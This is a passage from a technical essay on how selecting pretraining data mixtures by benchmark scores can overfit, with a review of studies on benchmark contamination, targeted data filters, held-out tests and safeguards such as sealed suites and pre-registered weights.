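where V_s and V_d are the variances of s and d. If size varies enough to make V_s nine times V_d, the correlation is 0.8. If all models have the same size, V_s is zero and the correlation is −1, although the effect of the data hasn't changed.

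*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed 19 subtasks of BBH across 4,395 models and found that adjusting for the number of parameters reduced the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explained only about half of the variance in the dominant factor, and a moderate correlation remained after the adjustment, so Kearns's claim that the factor is a stand-in for size is probably too strong. The remaining correlation may still partly reflect scale, because models with the same number of parameters can be trained on different amounts of text.

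Other results depend on which models and tests one compares. *BenchScope* found a correlation of about 0.5 between MATH and MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, across the whole leaderboard, and 0.32 after adjusting for model size. Among 188 mostly well-known models, however, the correlation was −0.64, and adjusting for size barely changed it. This may be partly because models that are weak on both tests rarely become well known. A developer's shortlist of good mixtures would have the same bias.

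*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that no link between commonsense tests and practical tasks remained statistically significant after controlling for model size, model family and scores on other tests, though the sample of models was too small to rule out a real link. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) controlled for a general capability index. The correlation between its own test and the benchmark Balrog then fell from 0.87 to 0.07, but the correlation between that test and the length of task a model can complete fell only from 0.83 to 0.74. General capability therefore accounts for almost all of the correlation between some pairs of tests, but not others.

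The models that Wettig and colleagues trained are a more direct test, because they all had the same size and amount of training text. Across the baseline and the 12 mixtures chosen for MMLU, HellaSwag or both, the two scores correlate at −0.57. The topic mixture chosen for MMLU raised MMLU from 30.3 to 32.3 and lowered HellaSwag from 57.5 to 52.7. Random mixtures might show a weaker negative correlation, since the researchers designed most of these mixtures to favour one test. But a developer who optimises an objective also chooses mixtures to favour certain tests.

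With a negative correlation, no average can represent both tests well. *BenchScope* proves that if two standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, the best weighted average with positive weights has a correlation with each of them of at most

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

The limit is 0.99 for ρ = 0.96, so the average loses almost nothing, but it falls to 0.46 for ρ = −0.57. Even on the large leaderboard, where all correlations were positive, random weights changed which model ranked first in 38% of trials, and the model that ranked first under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH.

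Changes to the data can still improve most abilities at once. Wettig and colleagues combined a mixture of topics and formats with a filter for educational web pages. Eight of the nine scores rose, and the average went from 51.6 to 56.2 with no extra training compute. Part of that gain probably came from replacing text of little use for anything. Such improvements run out once the mixture reaches the Pareto front, where raising one score means lowering another. A better search gets closer to that front, so the developer can rely less on a common factor to make the weights unimportant.

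### Text that resembles the tests

Adding training text that resembles a test can raise the test score, and a search guided by scores will add such text even if nobody intends it. In the mixtures that Wettig and colleagues chose for MMLU, which consists largely of academic questions, the share of science and technology pages rose from 4.1% to 26.3% and the share of academic writing from 2.7% to 16.8%. Both were close to the researchers' limit of 6.5 times the natural share. In the mixtures for HellaSwag, science and technology fell to 2.3%, while tutorials rose from 3.6% to 20.2%. Tutorials include pages from WikiHow, the instruction site from which HellaSwag takes many of its passages.

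Filters that score documents individually can have the same effect. The filter for educational pages shifted the topics in much the same direction as the search for MMLU did. Matching the filter's shares of topics and formats, without using its scores to choose documents, kept up to 84% of its benefit. The ranking method of Mizrahi and colleagues goes further by selecting documents for their similarity to benchmark examples.

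Training text can resemble a benchmark without causing overfitting, since a model has to read about science to learn it. In the same experiments, the mixture of topics and formats chosen for MMLU also raised the ARC-Easy score from 62.2 to 71.4. Overfitting occurs when the model learns things from the text that help only on the test, such as the test's question format, its most common subjects or the tricks that solve its puzzles.

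### Duplicates in meaning

A training example can resemble a test question so closely that it poses the same problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for such duplicates. They counted an example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question.

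The researchers took a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the text from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes. They converted each piece of text and each test question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists. For each question, a language model judged up to 100 of the closest matches in each dataset, and a stronger model rechecked the ones it accepted. The researchers also labelled 190 pairs by hand. The first model accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that the researchers had rejected. It missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs in which the overlap was only partial, so the true rates of overlap are probably higher than the reported ones.

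The researchers found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP and for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. Developers usually look for leaks by searching for shared strings of words, but no such method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. The researchers also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in one of the later training sets, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. They found no duplicates of MuSR.

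The figure for MBPP sounds worse than it is. One of its exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which is a common task in Python code. A corpus with no solution to it would be poor for teaching programming. For basic skills, learning the subject is hard to distinguish from training on the test.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half of each benchmark, with worked answers written by a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table gives accuracies in percent.

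| Test and kind of duplicate | Before | After, duplicated half | After, other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, same meaning | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | TrueDetective: 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | ARC-Challenge: 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | HumanEval: 55.3 → 49.2 |
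| MBPP, same meaning | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | HumanEval: 55.3 → 67.0 |

The model improved by about 22 points on both halves of MuSR, so it had learned to handle MuSR questions in general rather than simply memorising answers. But it did not improve on TrueDetective, another set of mystery stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, and testing on a held-out half of the same benchmark would not have revealed it.

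The evidence that the gains stop at the benchmark is weaker than the evidence for the gains. Random guessing gets about 24% on TrueDetective, so the test may have been too hard for this model to show any progress. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little in common with logic puzzles. HumanEval is the best match among the related tests, and the gain carried over to it when the duplicates were reworded but not when they were exact copies.

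Similarity alone did not raise the scores. When the researchers trained on the closest matches that were not duplicates, MuSR and MBPP scores hardly changed and the ZebraLogic score fell to 22.9%. But those examples also lacked the stronger model's worked answers, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of duplication.

A further experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. For each question in one half of MuSR, the researchers included four reworded duplicates in a set of 10,000 training examples, a rate that matched their estimate of how often duplicates occur naturally for MBPP. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than after training without duplicates. However, the researchers duplicated 125 questions at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the training set, which is a lot for one benchmark. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose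 because the model trained without duplicates got worse late in training.

If one source in the Olmo 3 data happens to contain many duplicates of test items, proxy models that train on more of that source will score higher on the test, even though nobody chose the data for its duplicates. The regression will attribute the gain to that source, and the search will raise its share.

### Giving every model the same preparation

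If some models have had more training for a benchmark than others, their ranking on it partly reflects that extra training. Zhang and colleagues measured how much by giving all 61 of their models the same preparation. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the training questions, chose the best version using separate validation questions, and then ran the test. This took 1,464 fine-tuned models.

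The benchmarks then agreed much better about which models were best. The average Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and τ increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average agreement of NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The first principal component explained 86% of the variance, up from 70%. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from unequal preparation.

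A developer can use the same procedure to check a mixture. If a model trained on mixture P beats one trained on mixture Q on a test, the developer can fine-tune both models on the test's training questions and compare them again. If the lead disappears, it probably came from familiarity with the test, but if it remains, it more likely reflects an ability the model can use on other tasks.

This check has weaknesses. Fine-tuning can hide differences that matter to users, who get the model without it. Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, and Zhang and colleagues left out several others on which fine-tuning often failed to help. The strong common factor in their study also rose with pretraining compute, so it may be much weaker among models that differ only in their data.

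### Picking the luckiest mixture

Suppose a developer tests 11 mixtures that are in fact equally good. Their measured averages will still differ because of sampling error, and the developer will pick the highest. The highest of 11 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard error of 0.007, roughly that of the CAMEL average calculated earlier, the chosen mixture looks about 0.011 better than it is. With 100 mixtures, the highest draw is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the overestimate grows to about 0.018. Both overestimates are larger than CAMEL's lead over SODM, which was 0.005.

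These figures assume independent errors. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, as assumed earlier for models that answer the same questions, the overestimates are multiplied by √0.5 and fall to 0.008 and 0.012.

The overestimate is concentrated in the noisiest tests. HumanEval contributed 77% of the sampling variance in the CAMEL average, so with independent errors it would also contribute about 77% of whatever lead the winner owes to chance. Dividing that contribution, in points, by HumanEval's weight of 0.15 gives nearly 6 points on the test, or about nine of its 164 problems. Similarly, *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) drops COPA, a test with only 100 questions, because it would have contributed about two-thirds of the variance in an average of nine tests.

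When mixtures do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. If the true scores and the errors are both normally distributed, the real part is on average

V_true / (V_true + V_noise)

where V_true is the variance of the true scores and V_noise is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, the developer should expect half of the lead over the average mixture to remain on new questions. Choosing the top scorer is still the best decision when all the scores are equally reliable. It is a mistake only to take its score at face value. Luck of this kind leads to the weak form of overfitting, since it gives no reason to expect losses on other tasks.

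### Errors in the predictions

Most searches choose a mixture by its predicted score rather than a measured one. The regression that makes the predictions averages over many proxy models, which removes some of the luck. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the best regression led to a better large model than taking the top mixture from the swarm. But a regression also has errors, which tend to be largest for mixtures unlike any the developer tried.

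The formula for the real part of a lead also applies here. Suppose true gains over the current recipe have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. A mixture close to the current one has a predicted gain of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.005, so its expected true gain is 0.016. A more extreme mixture has a predicted gain of 0.030 with a standard error of 0.030, so its expected true gain is 0.003. A search that compares only the predictions picks the extreme mixture and gives up most of the available gain.

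This is why a penalty for moving away from the natural proportions helped in the Olmix experiments. Searching less thoroughly did not have the same benefit. When Chen and colleagues drew random candidates and kept those with the best predictions, the resulting models were poor.

Wettig and colleagues also found that the mixture their search recommended changed with the random seed and the search settings until they added a similar penalty. On 50 mixtures not used in the fit, their predictions had rank correlations of about 0.9 with the measured losses of small models. Yet the topic mixture for both tests lowered the larger model's HellaSwag accuracy. The cause may be the change in model size, the change from predicting loss to measuring accuracy, or chance.

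Errors like these are easier to catch than other causes of overfitting, because the developer can train the full-size model, run the suite, and check whether the predicted gain appears. If it does, the developer still can't tell from the suite whether the gain extends to other tasks.

### Many rounds of revision

The search is usually one step in a longer process. While building three generations of Olmo models, Chen and colleagues repeatedly added, removed, split and rewrote datasets. Developers also change the suite and its weights. Each decision depends on earlier scores, often on the same test questions, so people can overfit to a suite even without running an optimiser.

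If a developer tries 20 equally good recipes over a year and keeps the one with the highest score, that recipe looks about 0.013 better than it is, under the same assumptions as before. A reader who sees only the final comparison can't correct for this, because the published standard error is calculated as if no other comparisons had been made. Dropping or reweighting tests after seeing the results gives the developer more chances to get a high score by luck.

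In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose a way to consult the same hidden data many times. The developer can use one set of questions freely, while a program keeps a second set hidden. For each comparison, the program calculates the result on both sets. If the two results are close, it returns the one from the open set, which reveals very little about the hidden questions. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden result with random noise added. The program allows a fixed number of these disagreements, after which the developer needs new questions.

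In one of their experiments, the labels were random, so no method could predict them with more than 50% accuracy. An analyst who reused an ordinary hidden set to choose variables got an apparent accuracy above 60%. With the protected set, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard for competitions in which people submit many models and see a score for each. The leaderboard reports a new best score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so competitors can't learn from small random differences. A developer could apply the same rule to data recipes. With a margin of 0.013, about the smallest difference that would be statistically significant in the CAMEL comparison, a lead of 0.005 would not count as an improvement.

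The mathematical guarantees are too weak for differences this small. For k submissions and n test questions, the Ladder's error is at most about

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

multiplied by a constant. With 100 submissions and 10,000 questions, this is 0.11 before the constant. The guarantee covers the worst case, including competitors who try to exploit the scores, and ordinary use may do much less damage. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which rankings on ImageNet, a heavily used image recognition benchmark, carried over to other image datasets.

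Both methods also need someone to keep the raw scores from the developer, which is impossible with public benchmarks that anyone can run. They also protect only against fitting a particular sample of questions. A model that has learned the style of MuSR would do just as well on a hidden set of new MuSR questions, so the program would confirm the gain. To find out whether the gain extends beyond MuSR-style questions, the developer needs different kinds of tests.

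## Held-out benchmarks: what experiments found and how developers limit overfitting

Benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which Mizrahi and colleagues developed at Apple, provides some of the most direct evidence on whether gains extend to different kinds of tests. It selects web pages that resemble benchmark questions, so researchers can target one set of tests, measure the model on another, and see how the choice of target changed it.

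### How BETR ranks documents

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* samples 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of the pool, and ranks them by how close each is in meaning to each benchmark example. A document's score depends on its best position in any ranking, so a document that closely matches one example scores higher than one that loosely matches hundreds. The paper then trains a simple text classifier to recognise the top 10% of the sample, runs it over the whole pool, and keeps the highest-scoring 10% of the text.

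The main target is a set of ten standard benchmarks called Core: MMLU, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, PIQA, SciQ, TriviaQA, WebQuestions and WinoGrande. Core includes the same number of examples from each so that large benchmarks don't dominate. This is a version of equal weighting, because the number of examples works like a benchmark weight.

The researchers trained over 500 models, with compute varying by a factor of a thousand. When BETR targeted the ten tests, models reached the same average score on them with 35% to 55% of the compute needed by models trained on data from the best existing filters.

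### Aiming at one benchmark

The researchers also aimed BETR at each of the ten tests separately. The table shows some of the results for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens.

| Target | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | LAMBADA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 68.2 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 59.2 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 67.0 | 58.7 |
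| LAMBADA | 53.1 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 75.5 | 52.1 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 74.0 | 62.3 |

Selecting data for HellaSwag gave an MMLU score of 28.7, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while selecting for MMLU itself gave 53.0. Without any selection, the average over the ten tests was 56.0. Selecting for a single test gave a lower average than that in five of the ten cases: HellaSwag, LAMBADA, PIQA, WebQuestions and WinoGrande.

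Aiming at all ten tests avoided the worst losses, but the compromise lowered scores more on some tests than on others. Compared with the models aimed at a single test, the joint model scored 1.6 points lower on HellaSwag, 4.1 lower on MMLU and 8.4 lower on TriviaQA, although each test supplied the same number of examples.

### A reversal on 39 other tests

To measure performance outside the target, the researchers used 39 further benchmarks, which they call Noncore. They targeted the original ten benchmarks with BETR in one run and the 39 in another, and compared both with DCLM-Baseline, the web dataset described earlier. These models also had 7 billion parameters but were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

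| Selection | Average on the ten | Average on the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Compared with DCLM-Baseline, the model aimed at the ten tests gained 1.7 points on them and lost 2.1 points on the others. This is the strong form of overfitting, with a gap of 3.8 points, and the same reversal appeared with a second pool of web text. If both averages are on comparable scales, this model would score higher than the baseline overall only if the ten tests had more than 55% of the total weight. Weighting all 49 tests equally would give the ten 20%.

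Mizrahi and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise it. The ten tests cover factual knowledge, commonsense and language understanding, and many data selection studies use fewer tests, so the problem isn't limited to unusually narrow suites.

However, the comparison favours the baseline. The 39 tests come from the evaluation suite of the DCLM project, which also produced DCLM-Baseline and used benchmark results to guide the design of its filter. Some of the tests had therefore probably influenced the baseline already, which may explain part of the 2.1-point deficit. A filter that nobody had tuned on either set of benchmarks would be a fairer reference.

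The model aimed at the 39 tests also had an advantage. For that target, the researchers used every available example, including test questions, and did not balance the numbers across benchmarks. They argue that using test questions matters little, citing a smaller experiment in which they aimed BETR at the ten tests. The average was 62.4 with test questions as the target and 62.3 with training questions. Removing web pages that shared strings of words with the tests also made little difference (62.3 against 62.5).

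This makes it unlikely that leaked questions explain the score of 46.4. But the experiment covered the ten tests rather than the 39, and it doesn't show what effect the unequal numbers of examples had or address the baseline's history. Even with test questions in its target, the model aimed at the 39 tests beat DCLM-Baseline on them by only 0.1 points. This could mean that the baseline already suited those tests well, or that selecting similar text helps little when the tests are so varied.

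The opposite comparison is cleaner. The model aimed at the 39 tests scored 65.0 on the ten, slightly above the baseline's 64.8, and on the second pool it scored 66.6 to the baseline's 65.9. The researchers didn't adjust the 39-test target after seeing these results. But they chose BETR's settings, such as the scoring rule, using averages over the ten tests, so those tests weren't completely unseen either.

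The experiment is good evidence that the gains on ten standard tests did not extend to a broader set, but weaker evidence about how much harm the narrow target did.

### Adding more tests to the target

Mizrahi and colleagues also started with one of the 39 tests as the target, added the others in random order, and measured the average score on the ten Core tests each time. The average stayed flat as the target grew from one to five tests, then rose steadily. This happened with two random orders and both pools of web text. The researchers conclude that a diverse target produces a generally capable model.

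Another of their results makes diversity look less decisive. They tried aiming BETR at ordinary collections of text instead of benchmarks. With DM Mathematics, a collection of computer-generated problems, the average on the ten tests was 60.4, compared with 60.9 with all 39 benchmarks and 56.0 with no selection. A single narrow source therefore gave about nine tenths of the improvement that all 39 benchmarks gave. One possible reason is that any set of clear questions and answers leads BETR to select explanatory text. A larger target is also more likely to include a test that resembles one of the ten.

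Li and colleagues cite this work to support their claim that CAMEL's mixtures generalise. But the target that generalised had 39 tests, while CAMEL's objective has seven, which is closer to the ten-test target that led to the reversal.

### Changing the target of a word-based filter

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, tested a much cruder way of selecting text, which compares only how often words occur. They measure the mismatch between a benchmark and a training corpus as

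H(Q, P) = −Σ_w Q(w) · log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) is that word's share in the corpus. The result is lower when the corpus uses the benchmark's common words more often. For each document, they calculate how H would change if they removed it, and they keep the 20% of documents that do most to lower H.

They aimed this filter at seven tests (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, SciQ, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SWAG) and held out four (LAMBADA, CommonsenseQA, BoolQ and SocialIQA). They trained each model on 70 billion tokens and repeated each setting with three random seeds. For models with 3.3 billion parameters trained on DCLM web text, the average on the targeted tests rose from 63.0 with random documents to 66.3 with the filter, and the held-out average rose from 48.8 to 49.6. Across both model sizes and both sources of web text, the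 held-out average stayed within 0.9 points of random selection, which is the weak form of overfitting.

With a smaller model, stricter filtering raised the average on the targeted benchmarks from 58.9 with all the documents to 62.5 with the best-matching 20%. The average on the held-out benchmarks stayed between 46.0 and 47.3, with no clear trend.

The researchers then changed the target to BoolQ, SocialIQA and LAMBADA. The table shows averages for the larger models.

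| Web text | Selection | Seven original tests | BoolQ, SocialIQA and LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Random | 62.95 | 58.42 |
| DCLM | Aimed at the seven | 66.26 | 59.44 |
| DCLM | Aimed at the three | 61.27 | 59.62 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Random | 62.80 | 52.61 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Aimed at the seven | 64.64 | 53.91 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Aimed at the three | 61.13 | 54.46 |

With the new target, the three tests rose by 1.2 and 1.9 points over random selection on the two sources, and the seven fell by 1.7 points on both. The fall suggests that the filter does not simply find text that helps with any benchmark. But the original selection, which was aimed at the seven, also raised the three tests by almost as much as the selection aimed at them did. A developer who checked only how selecting for the seven affected the three could easily conclude that the two groups measure much the same thing.

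The seven-test target also has implicit weights, because the researchers pool the words of all seven tests and longer tests therefore count for more. HellaSwag supplies 51% of the words and SWAG 34%, while ARC-Challenge supplies 0.7%. The results table weights the seven tests equally when it reports average accuracy, so the filter optimises for a different weighting from the one used to evaluate it.

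Kim and colleagues also ran BETR with the same seven targets. It raised the targeted average in all four combinations of model size and web text, but the held-out average fell 3.1 to 5.2 points below random selection. This supports the Apple finding with different models and tests. Most of the drop came from LAMBADA, where scores fell by 10 to 19 points, while the other three tests stayed within 2.3 points of random selection. The lower average therefore reflects a large loss in one ability rather than a general decline. The results also show that two methods with the same target can overfit to very different degrees.

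### Poolside's coding gains

In Poolside's experiment with its AutoMixer, the coding gains carried over to tests outside the target, while commonsense scores fell. Scores rose by an average of about 37% on the targeted coding tests and 30% on the held-out ones (LiveCodeBench, APTBench and BigCodeBench). Poolside concludes that its optimisation "generalizes meaningfully".

That conclusion is reasonable for coding, but these are relative changes, and the results table doesn't give the underlying scores. A score that rises from 5% to 7%, for example, has improved by 40%.

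AutoMixer includes a regression for commonsense, one of its five groups of abilities, so the formula allows commonsense a positive weight. Poolside describes the weighted sum but doesn't give the weights, so readers can't tell whether commonsense had a small weight and gains in other groups outweighed it, or whether its weight was zero.

### What makes a held-out test informative

Held-out tests that resemble the target, such as a new set of programming exercises, show whether a gain extends to new questions, while tests far from the target show whether the developer gave up another ability to get that gain. Averaging the two kinds can hide both results, as in the held-out check on CAMEL, where five of the seven tests closely resembled targeted ones.

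A held-out test's distance from the targeted tests is hard to judge from their content. Kim and colleagues compared the vocabulary of their seven targeted and four held-out tests and found that the two groups shared 60% of their words by frequency, about as much as each targeted test shared with the other six. Yet the score on LAMBADA, one of the held-out tests, fell sharply under BETR while the targeted average rose.

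As with duplicate tests, checking whether the same changes in data move both the held-out score and the targeted average is more useful, for instance in a swarm of proxy models from an earlier project. If the two rise and fall together across mixtures, the held-out test can confirm a gain but will rarely reveal a loss elsewhere. The test must also be able to show a change. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 2.0% on a set of LeetCode programming problems, which leaves almost no room to detect a decline.

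Secrecy also matters, but hiding some of a targeted benchmark's questions gives little protection against overfitting, as the MuSR experiment showed. In the Apple experiment, selecting documents with training questions worked as well as selecting them with test questions. When Kim and colleagues removed every training document that shared a 13-word string with a test, repeated the selection and retrained, their filter's lead over random selection fell only from 4.1 to 3.4 points. A benchmark is properly held out only if it is kept out of the developer's decisions as well as the training text.

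A held-out test also becomes less informative each time someone uses it to make a decision. If a developer tries 20 recipes and rejects those that do badly on the test, it has become a target, even if it has no weight in the formula. The reusable holdout limits how much each check reveals, but a simpler rule is to check once, after choosing the data. Automation makes that rule harder to enforce. Poolside uses AI agents to design, run and analyse small experiments, so a count of the developer's checks should include those made by agents.

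### A sealed suite

The Olmo team follows a rule of this kind. OlmoBaseEval, the evaluation suite in *Olmo 3*, has 43 tasks that the team uses to make decisions and four held-out benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), DeepMind Math (generated problems), LBPP (Python exercises), and BBH. The team did not run Olmo 3 on the held-out benchmarks before releasing the model.

The published scores allow a rough check. The next table compares the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with its predecessor of the same size, OLMo 2.

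| Ability | Tests used for decisions | Change | Held-out test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.9 → 61.9 | +8.0 | DeepMind Math: 22.0 → 29.6 | +7.6 |
| Code | 20.5 → 39.7 | +19.2 | LBPP: 8.2 → 21.8 | +13.6 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 75.3 → 74.5 | −0.8 | MMLU-Pro: 46.9 → 49.7 | +2.8 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 84.2 → 85.6 | +1.4 | MMLU-Pro, as above | +2.8 |

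The BBH score also rose, from 64.6 to 77.6. The large gains in mathematics and code also appear on tests that the team had not consulted, which is strong evidence that they weren't specific to the development tests. This doesn't show that the data mixture caused the gains, because the two models differ in other ways too.

Comparisons with other developers' models are harder to interpret. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has almost the same average as Olmo 3 on the mathematics tests used for decisions (62.0 against 61.9), but it leads on DeepMind Math by 40.3 to 29.6. Olmo 3's mathematical ability may be partly specific to the familiar tests, but other models may also have trained on problems similar to those in DeepMind Math, which is part of the Pile, a public collection of training text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous model, acknowledges this problem and says its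 team could promise only that its own models had not been run on the held-out tests before release. It asks all developers to set aside some tests and declare which ones.

The Olmo team chose each held-out benchmark to match an ability it was already targeting. These four benchmarks can show whether progress in mathematics or code is specific to certain benchmarks, but they are less likely to reveal damage to an ability the team never considered. Adding tests of abilities outside the objective would make such damage easier to detect.

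The main drawback of sealing a suite is that the developer discovers problems too late to fix them cheaply. If LBPP had shown no improvement, the team would have found out only after spending the full training budget. A suite can also be sealed for only one model, because anyone planning the next one can read the published scores. The developer then needs new tests or has to accept that the old ones are no longer fully held out.

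A developer can instead move more tests into the objective, so that fewer abilities have a weight of zero. But in the Apple experiment, the model aimed at the 39 tests scored 1.5 points lower on the ten usual benchmarks than the model aimed at those ten. Targeting more tests also leaves fewer for the final check, and a developer who targets every available benchmark has no independent way to find out whether the result generalises.

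### Penalties for leaving a prior mixture

Both Poolside and the Olmix researchers restrict how far the search can move from a starting mixture. Poolside minimises

−Σ_j w_j · f_j(x) + λ · D(x, x₀)

where x is the candidate mixture, f_j(x) is the predicted score for ability j, w_j is its weight, and x₀ is a mixture that people designed by hand. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

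D(x, x₀) = Σ_i x_i · ln(x_i / x₀_i)

D is zero when the two mixtures are identical and grows faster as they move apart. If the starting mixture is 90% web pages and 10% code, D is 0.15 for a 70–30 mixture and 0.51 for an even split. With λ = 0.05, moving from the 70–30 mixture to the even split adds about 0.018 to the penalty, so the search makes this move only if the predicted objective improves by more than that. This is a large improvement in bits per byte, since the regression-fitting methods that Chen and colleagues compared led to models only 0.012 apart.

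Poolside also sets a hard limit on the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. With a limit of 0.2, for example, the search could move at most 10% of the training text from some sources to others.

In the Olmix experiments, the penalty for leaving the natural proportions worked best at a strength of 0.05, the highest that Chen and colleagues tried. They tested the trained models on the same 52 tasks that the search had optimised for, so the result shows that a penalty protects against prediction errors but does not show that it improves performance on other tasks. It may help there indirectly, because a mixture close to the natural proportions is less likely to drop a source that other abilities depend on. But Poolside's commonsense scores fell even though it used both a penalty and a limit.

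A penalty for moving away from the starting mixture does more harm when that mixture is poor. The hand-made mixture for Poolside's earlier model, Laguna M.1, repeated some valuable sources too often, and a penalty that kept the new mixture close to one like it would preserve part of the mistake. Starting from natural proportions avoids people's earlier choices, but those proportions only reflect how much text of each kind exists. A strong penalty also rules out large changes that would have been improvements.

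### Fixing weights in advance and publishing alternatives

A developer can limit tuning of the objective after the fact by recording it before training any candidate mixtures. The record should include the tests, the scale of the scores, the weights, any limits on the mixture, and a rule for choosing between mixtures whose scores are too close to separate. This need not take much extra work. Poolside already stores the settings of every experiment as code in a shared repository and gives each run a unique identifier, and a file of weights in such a system would be a dated record.

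The drawback is that some of the choices will turn out to be wrong. A test may be too noisy, or a scoring program may have a bug. Developers can find many of these problems early by testing models that are not candidates. *Olmo 3* describes measuring noise with the last 50 checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model and ten models from other developers. Developers can't tell from these scores which new mixture will win, so removing a test at this stage can't favour one. Developers who have to change the objective later can publish the reason and also report the results under the original weights.

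A developer who commits in advance to an objective without any commonsense tests will still neglect commonsense. A sensitivity report helps by showing how the recommended mixture changes under other reasonable weights. At a minimum, it could cover the chosen weights, equal weights for each ability, and the chosen weights with each ability left out in turn. For each set of weights, it would list the recommended mixture and the predicted score on every benchmark.

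These calculations need no new proxy models. Chen and colleagues already published a similar analysis of another setting, the limit on how often training can repeat a source. As they relaxed the limit, the share of web pages about software development rose and the share about literature fell, which showed that part of the recommended mixture came from the limit rather than from the benchmarks.

The same analysis for weights would have shown that BETR's results depend heavily on the target, and that two of Kim and colleagues' seven tests dominate their filter. The analysis's weakness is that it relies on predictions, so checking an alternative weighting properly means training a larger model on the mixture it produces. If the budget allows only one check, the most useful alternative is probably the one that changes the mixture most while still using weights the developer would be willing to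 defend.
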